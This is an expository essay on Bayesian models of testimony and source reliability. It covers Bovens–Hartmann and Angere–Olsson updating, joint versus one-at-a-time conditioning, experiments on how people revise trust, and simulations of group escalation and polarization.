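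Using the same calibrator for every question can work better than using a different one for each. Bovens and Hartmann found this for middling values of the parameters, although two instruments do better than one at those values when testing a hypothesis directly. They said this difference first interested them in the problem. In the first example above, one calibrator brings belief to 77% and two bring it to 76%, because two plausible answers from the same calibrator make it more likely that the calibrator is working. With the improbable answers of the second example, two calibrators are better, leaving belief at 43% instead of 40%. The differences are small, so in practice the quality of the calibrators will usually matter more than their number.

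A hearer can also gain trust in an instrument from a theory of how it works. This added trust makes a positive reading more convincing if the theory is independent of the hypothesis, but can make it less convincing if the two are related. Suppose *h* and *r* are 0.5 and *a* is 0.4, so that a positive reading would raise belief to 78%. An expert then supplies a theory that raises trust in the instrument to 55%. If the theory is independent of the hypothesis, the same reading would raise belief to 80%. But if the theory is 80% likely when the hypothesis is true and 30% likely when it is false, belief reaches only 76%. The instrument is now more likely to work on average, but less likely to work if the hypothesis is false, so the chance of a false positive rises from 20% to 28%. This outweighs the rise in the chance of a true positive from 70% to 88%.

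## Trust as a range of possible reliabilities

In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a witness is either always right or guessing. Most real witnesses fall somewhere in between, and a few do worse than guessing. Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson developed a model that covers the whole range. Angere's *Knowledge in a Social Network* (2010) derives its equations, and Olsson's *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2011) proposes using computer simulations to find out which social practices, such as lying or asking a friend, lead people to true beliefs.

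In this model a source's reliability, *x*, can be any number from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with guessing at 0.5. The hearer doesn't know *x*, so the model represents her trust as a probability density, *t*(*x*), over the possible reliabilities. The area under this curve between two values is the probability that *x* lies between them. A hearer with no idea what to expect might start with a flat line, *t*(*x*) = 1. A mildly trusting one might start with *t*(*x*) = 2*x*, which gives a 75% chance that the source does better than guessing. The mean of the density, *M*, is the hearer's best single estimate of *x*. It is 0.5 for the flat line and 0.67 for 2*x*.

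### What one report changes

Suppose the source asserts a hypothesis with prior probability *h*. A source of reliability *x* does so with probability *hx* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *x*), because either the hypothesis is true and the source is right, or it is false and the source is wrong. Averaging over all the possible reliabilities puts *M* in place of *x*. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief and the new density:

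$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{report})=\frac{hM}{hM+(1-h)(1-M)}\qquad t_{\text{new}}(x)=t(x)\,\frac{hx+(1-h)(1-x)}{hM+(1-h)(1-M)}$$

The denominator in the second equation only rescales the curve so that the area under it remains 1.

For a single report, the density affects the hearer's belief only through its mean, *M*. The likelihood ratio is *M*/(1 − *M*), so the hearer learns nothing about the hypothesis when *M* = 0.5, and when *M* is lower, the report is evidence against what the source asserts. If *M* is 0.3 and the hearer starts out 50% confident in a claim, hearing the source assert it lowers that confidence to 30%.

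The change in trust depends on *h*. Working out the mean of the new density and subtracting the old one gives

$$M_{\text{new}}-M=\frac{(2h-1)\,V}{hM+(1-h)(1-M)}$$

where *V* is the variance of the density, a measure of how widely it spreads. Reports that the hearer expected (*h* above 0.5) therefore raise mean trust, and unexpected ones lower it. A hearer who is already sure how reliable the source is has a *V* close to zero and hardly changes her mind about it. At *h* = 0.5 the whole density stays as it was, while belief in the hypothesis moves to exactly *M*. (Angere's summary table lists no change in belief in this case, but the formula gives one unless *M* is also 0.5.)

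A contradiction reduces trust far less here than in the Bovens–Hartmann model, where it permanently eliminates trust. If a source with density 2*x* asserts a 50–50 claim and then denies it, belief in the claim returns to 50% and mean trust falls from 67% to 62.5%.

### Three reports from one source

Now let the same source assert the same claim three times. The hearer starts with *h* = 0.5 and *t*(*x*) = 2*x*, and updates after each report.

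| | Belief in the claim | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| After one | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After two | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| After three | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The first report can't affect trust, because the hearer had no view about the claim to compare it with. By the second report, she thinks the claim 67% likely, so she multiplies the density by (1 + *x*)/3. After rescaling, this gives 1.2*x*(1 + *x*), with a mean of 0.70. The third report matches a belief that is now firmer, so it raises trust again. All of this added trust comes from the source agreeing with a belief that its own earlier reports produced.

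These figures also depend on the step-by-step method treating the claim's truth and the source's reliability as independent before each new report, even though the previous report made them dependent. A calculation that keeps track of the dependence ends with a lower belief.

Another odd effect of the shortcut is that trust in a source changes only when that source speaks, so a second witness can't restore trust in the first. Suppose two witnesses, each with density 2*x*, assert in turn a claim that starts at 30%. Mean trust in the first falls to 62% and stays there, while mean trust in the second falls only to 66%, because by then the claim is more believable. The hearer trusted both equally at the start and they made the same claim, so the difference comes only from the order in which they spoke.

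### The same average, opposite conclusions

The effect of a single report depends only on *M*, but Angere shows that the effect of several reports also depends on the shape of the density. In his example, an inquirer investigates a true claim, and every result she gets is correct. (The model treats a person's own investigations as one more source.) She starts with a belief of just under 0.14 in the claim and a mean trust of 0.67 in her own methods. Angere ran the example three times, changing only the shape of the density.

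| Correct results so far | None | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, belief | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Run A, mean trust | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Run B, belief | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Run B, mean trust | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Run C, belief | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Run C, mean trust | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

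Starting from the density 2*x* reproduces the early figures of run A and shows what goes wrong. The first two results raise her belief to 0.29, but because both were unexpected, they also lower her trust to just under 0.5. From then on, she treats each correct result as evidence against the true claim. The claim then looks less likely to her, so the next correct result looks even more like a mistake. She ends up certain that the claim is false and that her perfect methods are almost always wrong.

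In run B, belief and trust both settle at 0.5, where neither equation changes them any further. A slightly higher or lower starting belief would have led to one of the other two outcomes. Runs B and C are hard to tell apart at first, with mean trust differing by only 0.01 after one result. Angere concludes that no single number can describe trust, and that adding a second for its stability isn't enough either. The outcome of *n* reports depends on the first *n* moments of the density, which are the averages of *x*, *x*² and so on up to *x*ⁿ.

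Run A is like the urn example with reversed colours. The fifty results fit both explanations equally well, so which one the inquirer favours depends on their starting beliefs.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, consider it a problem that the choice of priors can determine whether a report supports a claim or refutes it. They point out that if systematic liars are rare, a model that leaves them out may produce more accurate beliefs, because it can't misclassify an honest source as a liar. That seems a good reason to hesitate before taking a stranger's report as evidence for its opposite merely because it is surprising. The reason is weaker when the hearer has separate grounds for suspicion, as with a used-car dealer who praises the most expensive car on the lot.

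### What one number for reliability leaves out

The model assumes that a source is equally reliable whichever answer is true. Olsson calls such practices truth invariant, and thinks that most practices of interest to epistemologists are, including asking a friend and lying. He gives the counterexample of a meteorologist who forecasts rain every day, and so is always right when it rains and always wrong when it doesn't. He also concedes that many medical tests are better at detecting a disease than at ruling it out, or the reverse.

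Sources like these cannot be placed on a single scale from 0 to 1. The Bovens–Hartmann model can represent the meteorologist as an unreliable source with *a* = 1. Angere and Olsson's model can represent partial accuracy and systematic error, but not a lean towards one answer.

The equations also go wrong when a question has many possible answers. If a witness with density 2*x* names ticket 1 in McGrew's fair lottery with 100 tickets, *h* is 0.01, and the equations raise belief that ticket 1 won to only 2% and cut mean trust from 67% to about 50%. The error comes from the term (1 − *h*)(1 − *x*), which is right only if a mistaken witness always names ticket 1. A mistaken witness has 99 losing tickets to choose from. Dividing the term by 99 leaves trust unchanged and raises belief to 67%, which is correct. So the hearer can use the equations as they are for yes-or-no questions but has to adapt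 them for other questions.

### Sarah, Mark and Anna

Neither equation specifies the hearer's starting density. According to a recent argument in epistemology, the evidence often doesn't settle this, a situation described there as testimonial underdetermination.

Sarah's colleague Mark has told her for months that his work is going well, and she is 80% confident that he is competent and committed. Then another colleague, Anna, tells her that Mark's work is sloppy and that he may not care about the job. As far as Sarah knows, Anna has always been honest with her, but Anna recently lost an award to Mark.

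To estimate Anna's reliability, Sarah needs a reference class, a set of past reports similar enough to this one to be a guide. If she uses Anna's own track record, *M* might be 0.8, and her confidence in Mark would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If she uses complaints people have made about someone who just beat them to a prize, *M* might be 0.3. The complaint would then count in Mark's favour, raising her confidence in him from 0.8 to 0.9.

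According to the argument, Sarah's evidence leaves both classes open and favours neither, so she can't be rationally required to pick a particular one. She may reasonably adopt either and come to trust Mark more or less than before.

An obvious objection is that Sarah should suspend judgment. The author replies that a scientist should do so when every reasonable way of analysing the data leaves two hypotheses tied. But often one respectable statistical model clearly favours the first hypothesis and another clearly favours its rival. Scientists then normally rely provisionally on one model or average several. Requiring them to suspend judgment would mean rejecting much responsible science, and Sarah's position is like theirs.

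The author argues that she can't simply average the two reference classes, because her evidence also doesn't settle how much weight to give each. The author responds to the charge that her choice is then arbitrary by pointing to practical considerations that can guide it, such as the value of an existing friendship or the harm if her trust in Mark turns out to be misplaced.

The reply about averaging is the weakest of these. If scientists may average models without a principled set of weights, it is unclear why Sarah may not. Equal weights would give Anna a mean reliability of 0.55 and leave Sarah's confidence in Mark almost unchanged at 77%. The complaint is also evidence about which class fits. Given what Sarah believes about Mark, someone with reliability 0.3 would complain with probability 62%, and someone with reliability 0.8 with probability 32%. If she began with equal weights, she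 should now give the rivalry class about 66%. Whichever class she uses, the second equation also lowers her trust in Anna, because the complaint was unexpected.

None of this determines the weights Sarah had before Anna spoke, so the argument succeeds to that extent. But that is the familiar point that Bayes' rule doesn't supply its own priors, which isn't specific to testimony.

### Do people revise trust in this way?

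Collins and colleagues, including Olsson, designed their experiments partly to compare the two models. Participants read short texts on six topics, in which a reliable or an unreliable speaker made an expected or an unexpected claim. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations. In one text, described in the conference version, either a retired meteorologist or a five-year-old with a toy weather station gave the highest June temperature in Stockholm as either 23 or 15 degrees.

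In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing each claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. The experiment on the speakers' reliability had 131 participants. Most of these volunteers came from mailing lists at Lund University. The team then repeated both experiments with paid online participants, 79 in each, and dropped a topic about a Range Rover because people's first ratings showed that its claims weren't expected and unexpected as intended. These were the average changes:

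| | Volunteers | Paid online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, reliable speaker | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, unreliable speaker | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in the speaker, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the speaker, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

Angere and Olsson's model can produce the observed fall in belief after hearing from an unreliable speaker if *M* is below 0.5, but the basic Bovens–Hartmann model can't. The team concluded that their data fit Angere and Olsson's model better.

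There is some room for doubt because participants were asked how convincing the claim was, not how probable. A person might call a claim less convincing when it comes from a five-year-old, yet not think the opposite more likely. Participants could also tell from the speakers' descriptions whom to distrust. The drop therefore doesn't show that a surprising claim alone can make people treat an ordinary speaker as anti-reliable, as the inquirer does in run A.

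The model may explain the small online change in the last row, which looks like a failure to replicate. Volunteers who rated the unexpected claims before learning who made them gave an average of 2.96 out of 10. Online participants gave 4.31, which is not far below the midpoint, where a report should not change trust. If those ratings are roughly ten times the probabilities, the factor 2*h* − 1 is −0.41 for the volunteers and −0.14 for the online participants, so the online drop should have been only about a third as large. With 79 participants, an effect of that size would be easy to miss.

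A final experiment, with 416 online participants, did not mention reliability. One group read that Michael, a nurse, had told someone that having plenty to drink was one of the best remedies for a severe cough, which was an expected claim. Another group read that he had recommended Valium, which was unexpected, and a control group read no first claim. All participants then read that Michael had said a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes, and they rated only this claim. Participants who had read the expected first claim rated it 0.64 points higher than those who had read the unexpected one, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.05.

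So people seem to carry trust from one claim to the next without prompting. Most of the difference came from the unexpected claims. After an unexpected claim, the second claim scored 0.56 points lower than in the control group, though this comparison was inconclusive by the team's own criterion. After an expected claim, it scored only 0.09 points higher. Online participants who rated speakers directly showed the reverse pattern, so these experiments don't establish whether people gain trust more readily than they lose it.

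Angere calls hearers generalists if they keep one density for each source, whatever the subject, and particularists if they keep a separate density for each question. He thinks particularists are better off because few people are equally reliable about everything. The participants in the last experiment behaved at least somewhat like generalists, although the second claim was always on a subject close to the first.

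A generalist is also easier to manipulate. Suppose the hearer starts with a flat density over a stranger's reliability, and he tells her three unrelated things that she already considered 90% likely. Her mean trust in him rises from 50% to 78%. If he then makes a claim about which she has no opinion, she will believe it with 78% confidence, although she has never checked anything he said.

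## Does learning trust from reports make beliefs more accurate?

The inquirer in run A received fifty correct results and ended up certain of a falsehood. Either learning trust from reports is a mistake, or Angere and Olsson's equations do it badly, because they ignore the dependence that each report creates between the claim's truth and the source's reliability. An inquirer can account for this dependence by conditioning on all the reports jointly. This means starting from the original prior and trust density, and calculating how probable the whole series of reports is if the claim is true and if it is false.

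### All the reports at once

Take again a source that asserts the same claim *n* times, with *h* = 0.5 and *t*(*x*) = 2*x*. If the claim is true, a source of reliability *x* asserts it every time with probability *x*ⁿ, and if it is false, with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Averaging over the density gives

$$P(n\text{ reports}\mid\text{true})=\int_0^1 2x\,x^n\,dx=\frac{2}{n+2}\qquad P(n\text{ reports}\mid\text{false})=\int_0^1 2x\,(1-x)^n\,dx=\frac{2}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

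The series is *n* + 1 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so a hearer who began at 50–50 ends up assigning the claim a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

| Identical reports | Belief, all reports jointly | Belief, one report at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.92 | above 0.9999 |

The extra confidence comes from how the one-at-a-time method handles the second report. Mean trust after the first report is still 67%, but this averages two cases. If the claim is true, the source has just been right, and its expected reliability is 75%. If the claim is false, the source has just been wrong, and its expected reliability is 50%. A second "yes" therefore has a probability of 75% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The first report has linked belief and trust, because if the claim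 is false, the source is probably a poor one and may well repeat its mistake. The one-at-a-time method discards this link by using 67% in both cases, and so gets a ratio of 2.

In the joint calculation, each repetition counts for less than the one before, with ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.33. In the other calculation, the ratios are 2, 2 and 2.33, because the source gains trust by repeating itself.

The same correction also prevents the collapse in run A. The inquirer started with a belief of just under 0.14 and the density 2*x*. If each correct result had increased her odds as in the formula above, her belief would have been about 49% after five results, 64% after ten and 89% after fifty, with mean trust in her methods at 88%. The shortcut instead gave a belief of zero and mean trust of 4%. So the shortcut caused the collapse, and a hearer with the same starting opinions who kept track of the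 dependence would have moved toward the truth.

The shortcut also makes the order of the reports matter. Suppose the source says yes three times and no three times. If the hearer conditions on all six reports jointly, she returns to 50% in either order, because only the number of each answer counts. If she updates one report at a time, she ends at 56% when the yes answers come first and at 44% when the no answers do. The results differ because she judges the later reports using the belief she formed from the early ones. This seems irrational, since both orders contain the same evidence.

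In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a witness who contradicts themselves loses all trust because the hearer conditions on the reports jointly. This no longer happens if the hearer applies the equations one report at a time. In the running example, with *h* at 0.3 and *r* and *a* at 0.5, a "yes" followed by a "no" from the same witness should leave trust at zero and belief back at 30%, but updating one report at a time leaves trust at 34% and belief at 37%. After two assertions, it gives 40% for trust and 74% for belief, where the joint calculation gives 55% and 68%, so the hearer trusts the witness too little and is too sure of the claim.

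Updating this way is a shortcut that is hardly needed with one source and one yes-or-no question, because the hearer only has to remember how many times the source said yes and how many times it said no. But in a large network, each claim links the reliabilities of all the sources who spoke about it, and each source links all the claims it spoke about. Simulations of such networks use the shortcut because tracking all these links takes a lot of computation, and people presumably can't track them either.

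People may also make a cruder mistake. In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng propose that people "pre-screen" experts, using an expert's signals to decide how credible the expert is before forming a belief about the subject. In the running example, the single report lowers a pre-screener's trust from 50% to 37.5%. The pre-screener then weighs the same report as if trust had been 37.5% all along, so belief rises to only 49% when it should rise to 56%.

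This is easy to confuse with the correct procedure. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models an agent that is unsure whether a signal comes from the experiment described to it. The agent's posterior is an average of two Bayesian posteriors, one for each possible origin, weighted by the *updated* trust. The weighted average that gave 56% in the running example has the same form. The pre-screener, however, in effect lets the report lower trust twice, first to 37.5% and then to 26%.

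### Where endless reports lead

Conditioning jointly removes the order effects and the worst overconfidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the hearer will learn the truth, no matter how many reports the source makes.

Suppose a source gives *n* separate reports on one question and a fraction *f* of them say yes. If the claim is true, a source of reliability *x* produces this record with a probability proportional to

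$$x^{fn}(1-x)^{(1-f)n}$$

which is highest at *x* = *f*. If the claim is false, *x* and 1 − *x* change places, and the peak is at *x* = 1 − *f*. The two curves are mirror images with the same height. As *n* grows they become so narrow that only the trust density at each peak matters, and so

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{reports})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{reports})}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{h}{1-h}\times\frac{t(f)}{t(1-f)}$$

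With *h* = 0.5, *t*(*x*) = 2*x* and *f* = 0.8, the ratio is 1.6 to 0.4, so belief approaches 0.8. For this density, the exact belief after *k* assertions in *n* reports is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 75% after 8 out of 10, 79.4% after 80 out of 100 and 79.9% after 800 out of 1,000. A million more reports would make the hearer surer that 80% of reports assert the claim but hardly any surer that the claim is true, just as more draws wouldn't show whether the urn's colours are reversed.

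In most Bayesian problems, enough data make the starting opinions irrelevant. Here the final belief still depends on the trust density and *h*, however many reports arrive. Two hearers who share the density 2*x* but start with 30% and 70% belief in the claim will end at 63% and 90% when *f* is 0.8, even though they will agree about what the source will say next.

The economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) proved a more general version of this result in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*. They were challenging the common assumption that people with enough shared experience will come to hold the same beliefs. In their model, each hearer has one probability density for how often a signal is right when the answer is yes and another for when it is no, so the model also covers sources that lean towards one answer. If both densities are positive everywhere from 0 to 1,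 no hearer ever becomes certain, and two hearers who interpret signals alike but start with different priors never fully agree.

If a hearer gives no probability to reliabilities of one half or less, *t*(1 − *f*) is zero whenever *f* is above one half, so the odds go to infinity and she becomes certain of whatever the source says more often. Acemoglu and colleagues show that such hearers expect to learn the truth and to agree. The trust prior therefore has a lasting effect only if the hearer gives some probability to sources that are worse than guessing. Even then, its effect may be slight. A density proportional to *x*¹⁹(1 − *x*)⁹ has the same mean as 2*x* but is more concentrated around it. If 60% of the reports say yes, a hearer with this density ends up 98% sure that the answer is yes, compared with 60% for a hearer with 2*x*.

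A lopsided record can be less convincing than a mixed one. Suppose a hearer is 90% sure that a source's reliability is between 0.75 and 0.85, and otherwise has no idea what it is. If 80% of an endless series of reports say yes, her belief that the answer is yes rises from 50% to 99%. If 95% say yes, her belief stays at 50%, because the source's reliability must be 0.95 if the answer is yes or 0.05 if it is no, and she considered those values equally unlikely.

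*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) uses an example to argue that this is reasonable, though it may look like a defect of the mathematics. A university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it are a good reason to promote a candidate, and five are a better one. But if the candidate has 2,000 papers in it, she should start to doubt what she heard about the journal. Likewise, nuclear residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons programme, but residue in every building in the country suggests that the detectors are responding to something else.

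A second hearer who expects a reliability between 0.65 and 0.75 would learn nothing from the record that convinced the first. Before any reports arrive, each expects to learn the truth and expects the other to fail. Acemoglu and colleagues show that hearers can end up disagreeing like this even when both are almost certain how reliable the reports are and almost agree about it. Whether the disagreement vanishes as their uncertainty shrinks depends on how fast their probability densities for the reliability fall away from the expected value. It vanishes with thin tails, like those of the normal distribution, but can persist with heavy tails.

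### A test in simulated worlds

Whether learning trust makes beliefs more accurate in practice depends on what the hearer would do otherwise. The obvious alternative is to assume a fixed, moderate reliability for every stranger. *Knowledge through social networks* suggests 0.66, on the grounds that nobody would bother to communicate if people weren't at least somewhat more often right than wrong.

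Hahn and colleagues compared the two policies by simulation. In each run, a source gave ten reports on one yes-or-no question. The learning agent began with the density 2*x* and updated its belief and trust after each report, using Angere and Olsson's equations. A second agent kept its trust at 0.66 throughout, and a third knew the source's true reliability. All three began with 50% belief in the hypothesis. The team tested 21 reliabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and 21 base rates (how often the hypothesis was true). They ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. They scored the final belief by its squared distance from the truth, so zero is perfect, an agent who always says 50% gets 0.25, and one who is certain of the wrong answer gets 1.

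The learner and the fixed-trust agent scored almost the same across the range of reliabilities. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that the learner did slightly worse when the source was right well over half the time. They later added a Bovens–Hartmann agent that updated one report at a time. Its accuracy was nearly identical to the other learner's, even though the two models describe an unreliable source very differently.

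Part of the explanation is that when a source is good, learning how much to trust it can improve accuracy very little. Suppose the source is right 80% of the time and gives eight correct reports and two wrong ones. The fixed-trust agent ends up about 98% sure of the truth, an error of roughly 0.0003, even though its estimate of the source's reliability is far from 80%. More generally, an agent with fixed trust above one half follows the majority of the reports, and the majority is eventually right for any source better than guessing. A mistaken estimate of reliability affects how fast the agent's belief approaches the truth.

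Both agents fail completely when the source consistently lies. As in the three-report example, the source gains the learner's trust by repeating itself. After ten reports, the learner is more than 99.99% sure of the wrong answer and trusts the liar more than it did at the start, even though the density 2*x* allows for liars.

The formulas above suggest that joint conditioning would help with liars and hurt with honest sources. With the consistent liar, a joint learner would be 92% sure of the falsehood, an error of 0.84 instead of nearly 1. But after eight correct reports out of ten, it would be only 75% sure of the truth, an error of 0.06, which is far worse than fixed trust. That caution is appropriate if sources that are wrong 80% of the time are a quarter as common as sources that are right 80% of the time, as 2*x* implies. It is unnecessary if such unreliable sources hardly exist. Whether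 learning does better than fixed trust therefore depends largely on how common anti-reliable sources are.

In a second experiment, the agents started with the true base rate as their prior, which helped the learner considerably. For base rates near 0 or 1, its mean trust after ten reports came close to the source's real reliability, and its beliefs about what anti-reliable sources reported were noticeably more accurate than those of the fixed-trust and Bovens–Hartmann agents. It still made large errors with anti-reliable sources over much of the range of base rates. Merdes (2018) writes in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, a published version of the simulation code, that the learner's strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough.

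But when the base rate was extreme and the source was good, the informed learner, who knew the base rate, did worse than both the fixed-trust agent and a learner who had started at 50–50. Suppose the base rate is 10% and a source says yes ten times. A perfect source reporting an unlikely truth and a liar denying a likely one would give the same reports. As in run A, two unexpected reports are enough to bring mean trust below 50%. Every further "yes" then counts against the hypothesis, as it should if the source is lying, but this misleads the learner if the source is honest. The team found that at extreme base rates the learners behaved almost like an agent who ignores the reports and states the base rate.

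### Faster at first

A final score after ten reports doesn't measure speed, and on speed the later results of von Sydow and colleagues are more favorable to learning. They simulated groups of 50 agents over 50 steps, with a hypothesis that was always true. At each step, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving a report from the world. In one version, agents could also share their beliefs once they were at least 80% sure. In another, they received the same reports from the world but worked alone. Each version had learners and fixed-trust agents, and the team ran each 100 times.

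When the world's reports were 66% reliable, the communicating learners were well ahead after about 20 steps, followed by the communicating agents with fixed trust. The isolated agents were far behind, with the learners slightly ahead of those with fixed trust. Later the communicating fixed-trust agents overtook the communicating learners, because some groups of learners had settled on a wrong answer or permanently split. At reliabilities of 80% and 90%, the communicating learners kept their lead, and all four kinds of agent approached the truth.

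The team expects that at 66% the isolated fixed-trust agents would eventually be the most accurate, since they learn slowly but can't get stuck in a feedback loop. The simulations end too early to show this. With a 10% chance of a report at each step, an isolated agent has received an average of two reports by step 20 and five by step 50.

The early lead can matter. If the hypothesis is that there is a tiger in the forest, an agent who becomes confident quickly has an advantage over one who becomes confident correctly but late. But some of that speed is the overconfidence in the table above, which looks like insight here because the hypothesis was always true and most of the evidence pointed the right way. The team also measured error as plain distance from the truth. Squared error would have narrowed the learners' lead because it penalizes the groups that went badly wrong more heavily. The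 researchers report that they could not fully agree on what the results mean.

### Is the learning idle?

The same team has a more fundamental objection to the joint calculation. Conditioning on ten reports at once gives the same belief as conditioning on them in turn, so the belief depends only on the reports and the hearer's initial trust. The revised trust is never used to calculate anything else. On this view, the joint calculation is correct but doesn't really learn about reliability at all, while the shortcut learns about it wrongly.

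For a single question this is close to true. In the joint calculation, the hearer weighed the second report using two figures for her mean trust after the first, 75% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. She did not use her overall mean trust, 67%. So she used what she had learned about the source, but only as these two separate figures, and she could have skipped this step by using the formula for *n* reports. The same holds with more independent sources, since each contributes a likelihood ratio that depends on its own record and on the hearer's initial trust in it.

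But sources seldom speak about only one thing, and revised trust in a source changes how much the hearer should believe its other claims. Suppose the source has asserted claim A three times, with *h* = 0.5 and *t*(*x*) = 2*x* as before. Belief in A is 80%, and mean trust has risen from 67% to 73%. If the source now makes an unrelated claim, B, about which the hearer has no opinion, she should believe it with 73% confidence, up from 67% without the reports about A.

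Conversely, if the hearer finds out that B is true, she has evidence that the source is reliable, and her belief in A should rise from 80% to 91%. Even without finding out, if she already considered B 90% likely, hearing the source assert it should raise her belief in A to 89%.

The one-at-a-time method misses this second effect because it never goes back to revise belief in A. It still calculates trust correctly when every report concerns a new and unrelated claim, because no earlier report has linked that claim to the source's reliability. So the stranger who gained 78% trust by saying three plausible things would have gained the same amount from a hearer who calculated jointly.

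In the simulations, each source answered only one question, which is the setting where learning trust helps least. When many sources answer many questions, the pattern of agreement among them can sometimes determine how reliable each one is.

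## How trust confirms itself in groups

In the models so far, the sources never listen to the hearer or to each other. In a group, everyone is both a source and a hearer, so one member may persuade another, hear the same claim back from her, and take it as confirmation.

Angere and Olsson built a computer program, Laputa, to study such groups. It applies their equations for belief and trust to a network of agents trying to answer the same yes-or-no question.

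### How Laputa works

Each agent starts with some degree of belief in the claim and has a private source of evidence, called inquiry, such as an experiment or an acquaintance outside the network. The agent doesn't know how accurate her inquiry is, so she keeps a trust density for it, and another for each agent she can hear from. A run consists of a series of steps, and at each step:

1. Some agents receive a "yes" or "no" from their own inquiry.
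2. Agents who are sure enough may speak. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent says yes only if her belief is at least 90%, and no only if it is at most 10%. She doesn't pass on her reasons or her degree of belief.
3. Each agent multiplies her odds by one likelihood ratio for every message she received, as if the messages were conditionally independent. An agent who is 80% confident and hears yes from two sources, with mean trust of 70% and 90%, moves to 99%.
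4. She raises or lowers her trust in each of those sources, depending on whether its message agreed with the belief she held before the step.

By convention, the claim is true. The main measure of success is veritistic value, proposed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It is the group's average belief in the truth at the end minus its average at the start. Polarization is the standard deviation of the members' beliefs. It is 0 if they all agree and 0.5 if half are certain the claim is true and half are certain it is false. Laputa can generate thousands of random networks and average the results.

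### Agreement without evidence

Suppose two agents are each 70% confident in a claim, each has the trust density 2*x* for the other, and each says yes whenever its confidence is above 66%. Neither conducts any inquiry. After one exchange, each is 82% confident, and mean trust has risen from 67% to 71%. After a second exchange, confidence is 92% and mean trust 76%, and after a third, 97% and 80%. Each agreement raises the agents' trust in each other, so the likelihood ratio of a "yes" grows from 2 in the first exchange to 2.4 in the second and 3.1 in the third.

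The agents received no outside evidence during the conversation. If both based their 70% on the same facts, they should still be at 70%. Even if they started at 50–50 and each reached 70% on separate evidence, pooling it would justify only 84%. After the first exchange, each could have predicted that the other would say yes again, so hearing it should have changed nothing. But the equations give that second "yes" a probability of only 63%, so they count it as new evidence.

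The same thing happens in larger groups. *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson, 2013) simulated 1,000 networks in which everyone could hear everyone else and nobody made inquiries of their own. Members began slightly inclined to believe the claim and somewhat trusting of each other, with thresholds around 0.75. After ten steps, nearly all of them were close to certain that the claim was true. If they had begun slightly inclined to disbelieve it, they would have become just as certain that it was false.

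Psychologists have found a milder version of this in real discussions. In one experiment, moderately profeminist women became more strongly profeminist after talking together. Psychologists call this group polarization, although the members end up agreeing. Olsson later called it escalation and kept "polarization" for groups that split, which is less confusing.

### How a group splits

Now suppose an agent who is 70% confident has two neighbours. At every step, one says yes and the other says no. She starts with the density 2*x* for both.

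| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim | 70% | 70% | 78% | 89% | 97% |
| Trust in the neighbour who says yes | 67% | 71% | 74% | 78% | 81% |
| Trust in the neighbour who says no | 67% | 62% | 56% | 49% | 40% |

At the first step, the two messages cancel out. But she expected the "yes", so she now trusts the neighbour who said it more, and at the second step the same pair of messages raises her belief. After the third step, her trust in the dissenter is below 50%. From then on, she treats each "no" as evidence for yes, so both neighbours' messages raise her belief. If her trust had been fixed at 67%, her belief would have stayed at 70%. Another agent who started at 30% and heard the same messages would end at 3%.

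Agents can split even if they start out agreeing. Olsson traced a run with two agents who both leaned towards yes but distrusted each other, with mean trust of 0.38. Each said yes and took the other's "yes" as evidence for no. Both became less confident in yes, but one agent stayed above the 0.58 threshold for saying it and said yes again, which pushed the other towards no. When the second agent then said no, the first took that as evidence for yes. They ended up certain of opposite answers, though both had said what they believed throughout.

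In Olsson's larger simulations, groups escalated when members trusted honest neighbours or distrusted lying ones, since reversing a lie recovers what the liar believes. When trust and honesty didn't match, groups typically split. The evidence for the splits is less firm, because the simulation program, Laputa, pooled the final beliefs from all the networks, and Olsson relied partly on individual networks displayed on screen.

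Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, tested much more thoroughly whether groups split. Each group had 50 members, whose inquiry was right about 60% of the time, and ran for 30 steps. The team combined five patterns of starting belief with 57 trust settings, making 285 kinds of group, and averaged over 20,000 runs. Every kind polarized to some degree, and most reached the maximum. Groups still polarized when the team switched off trust updating, but more slowly. The team had to collect the data for that check by hand.

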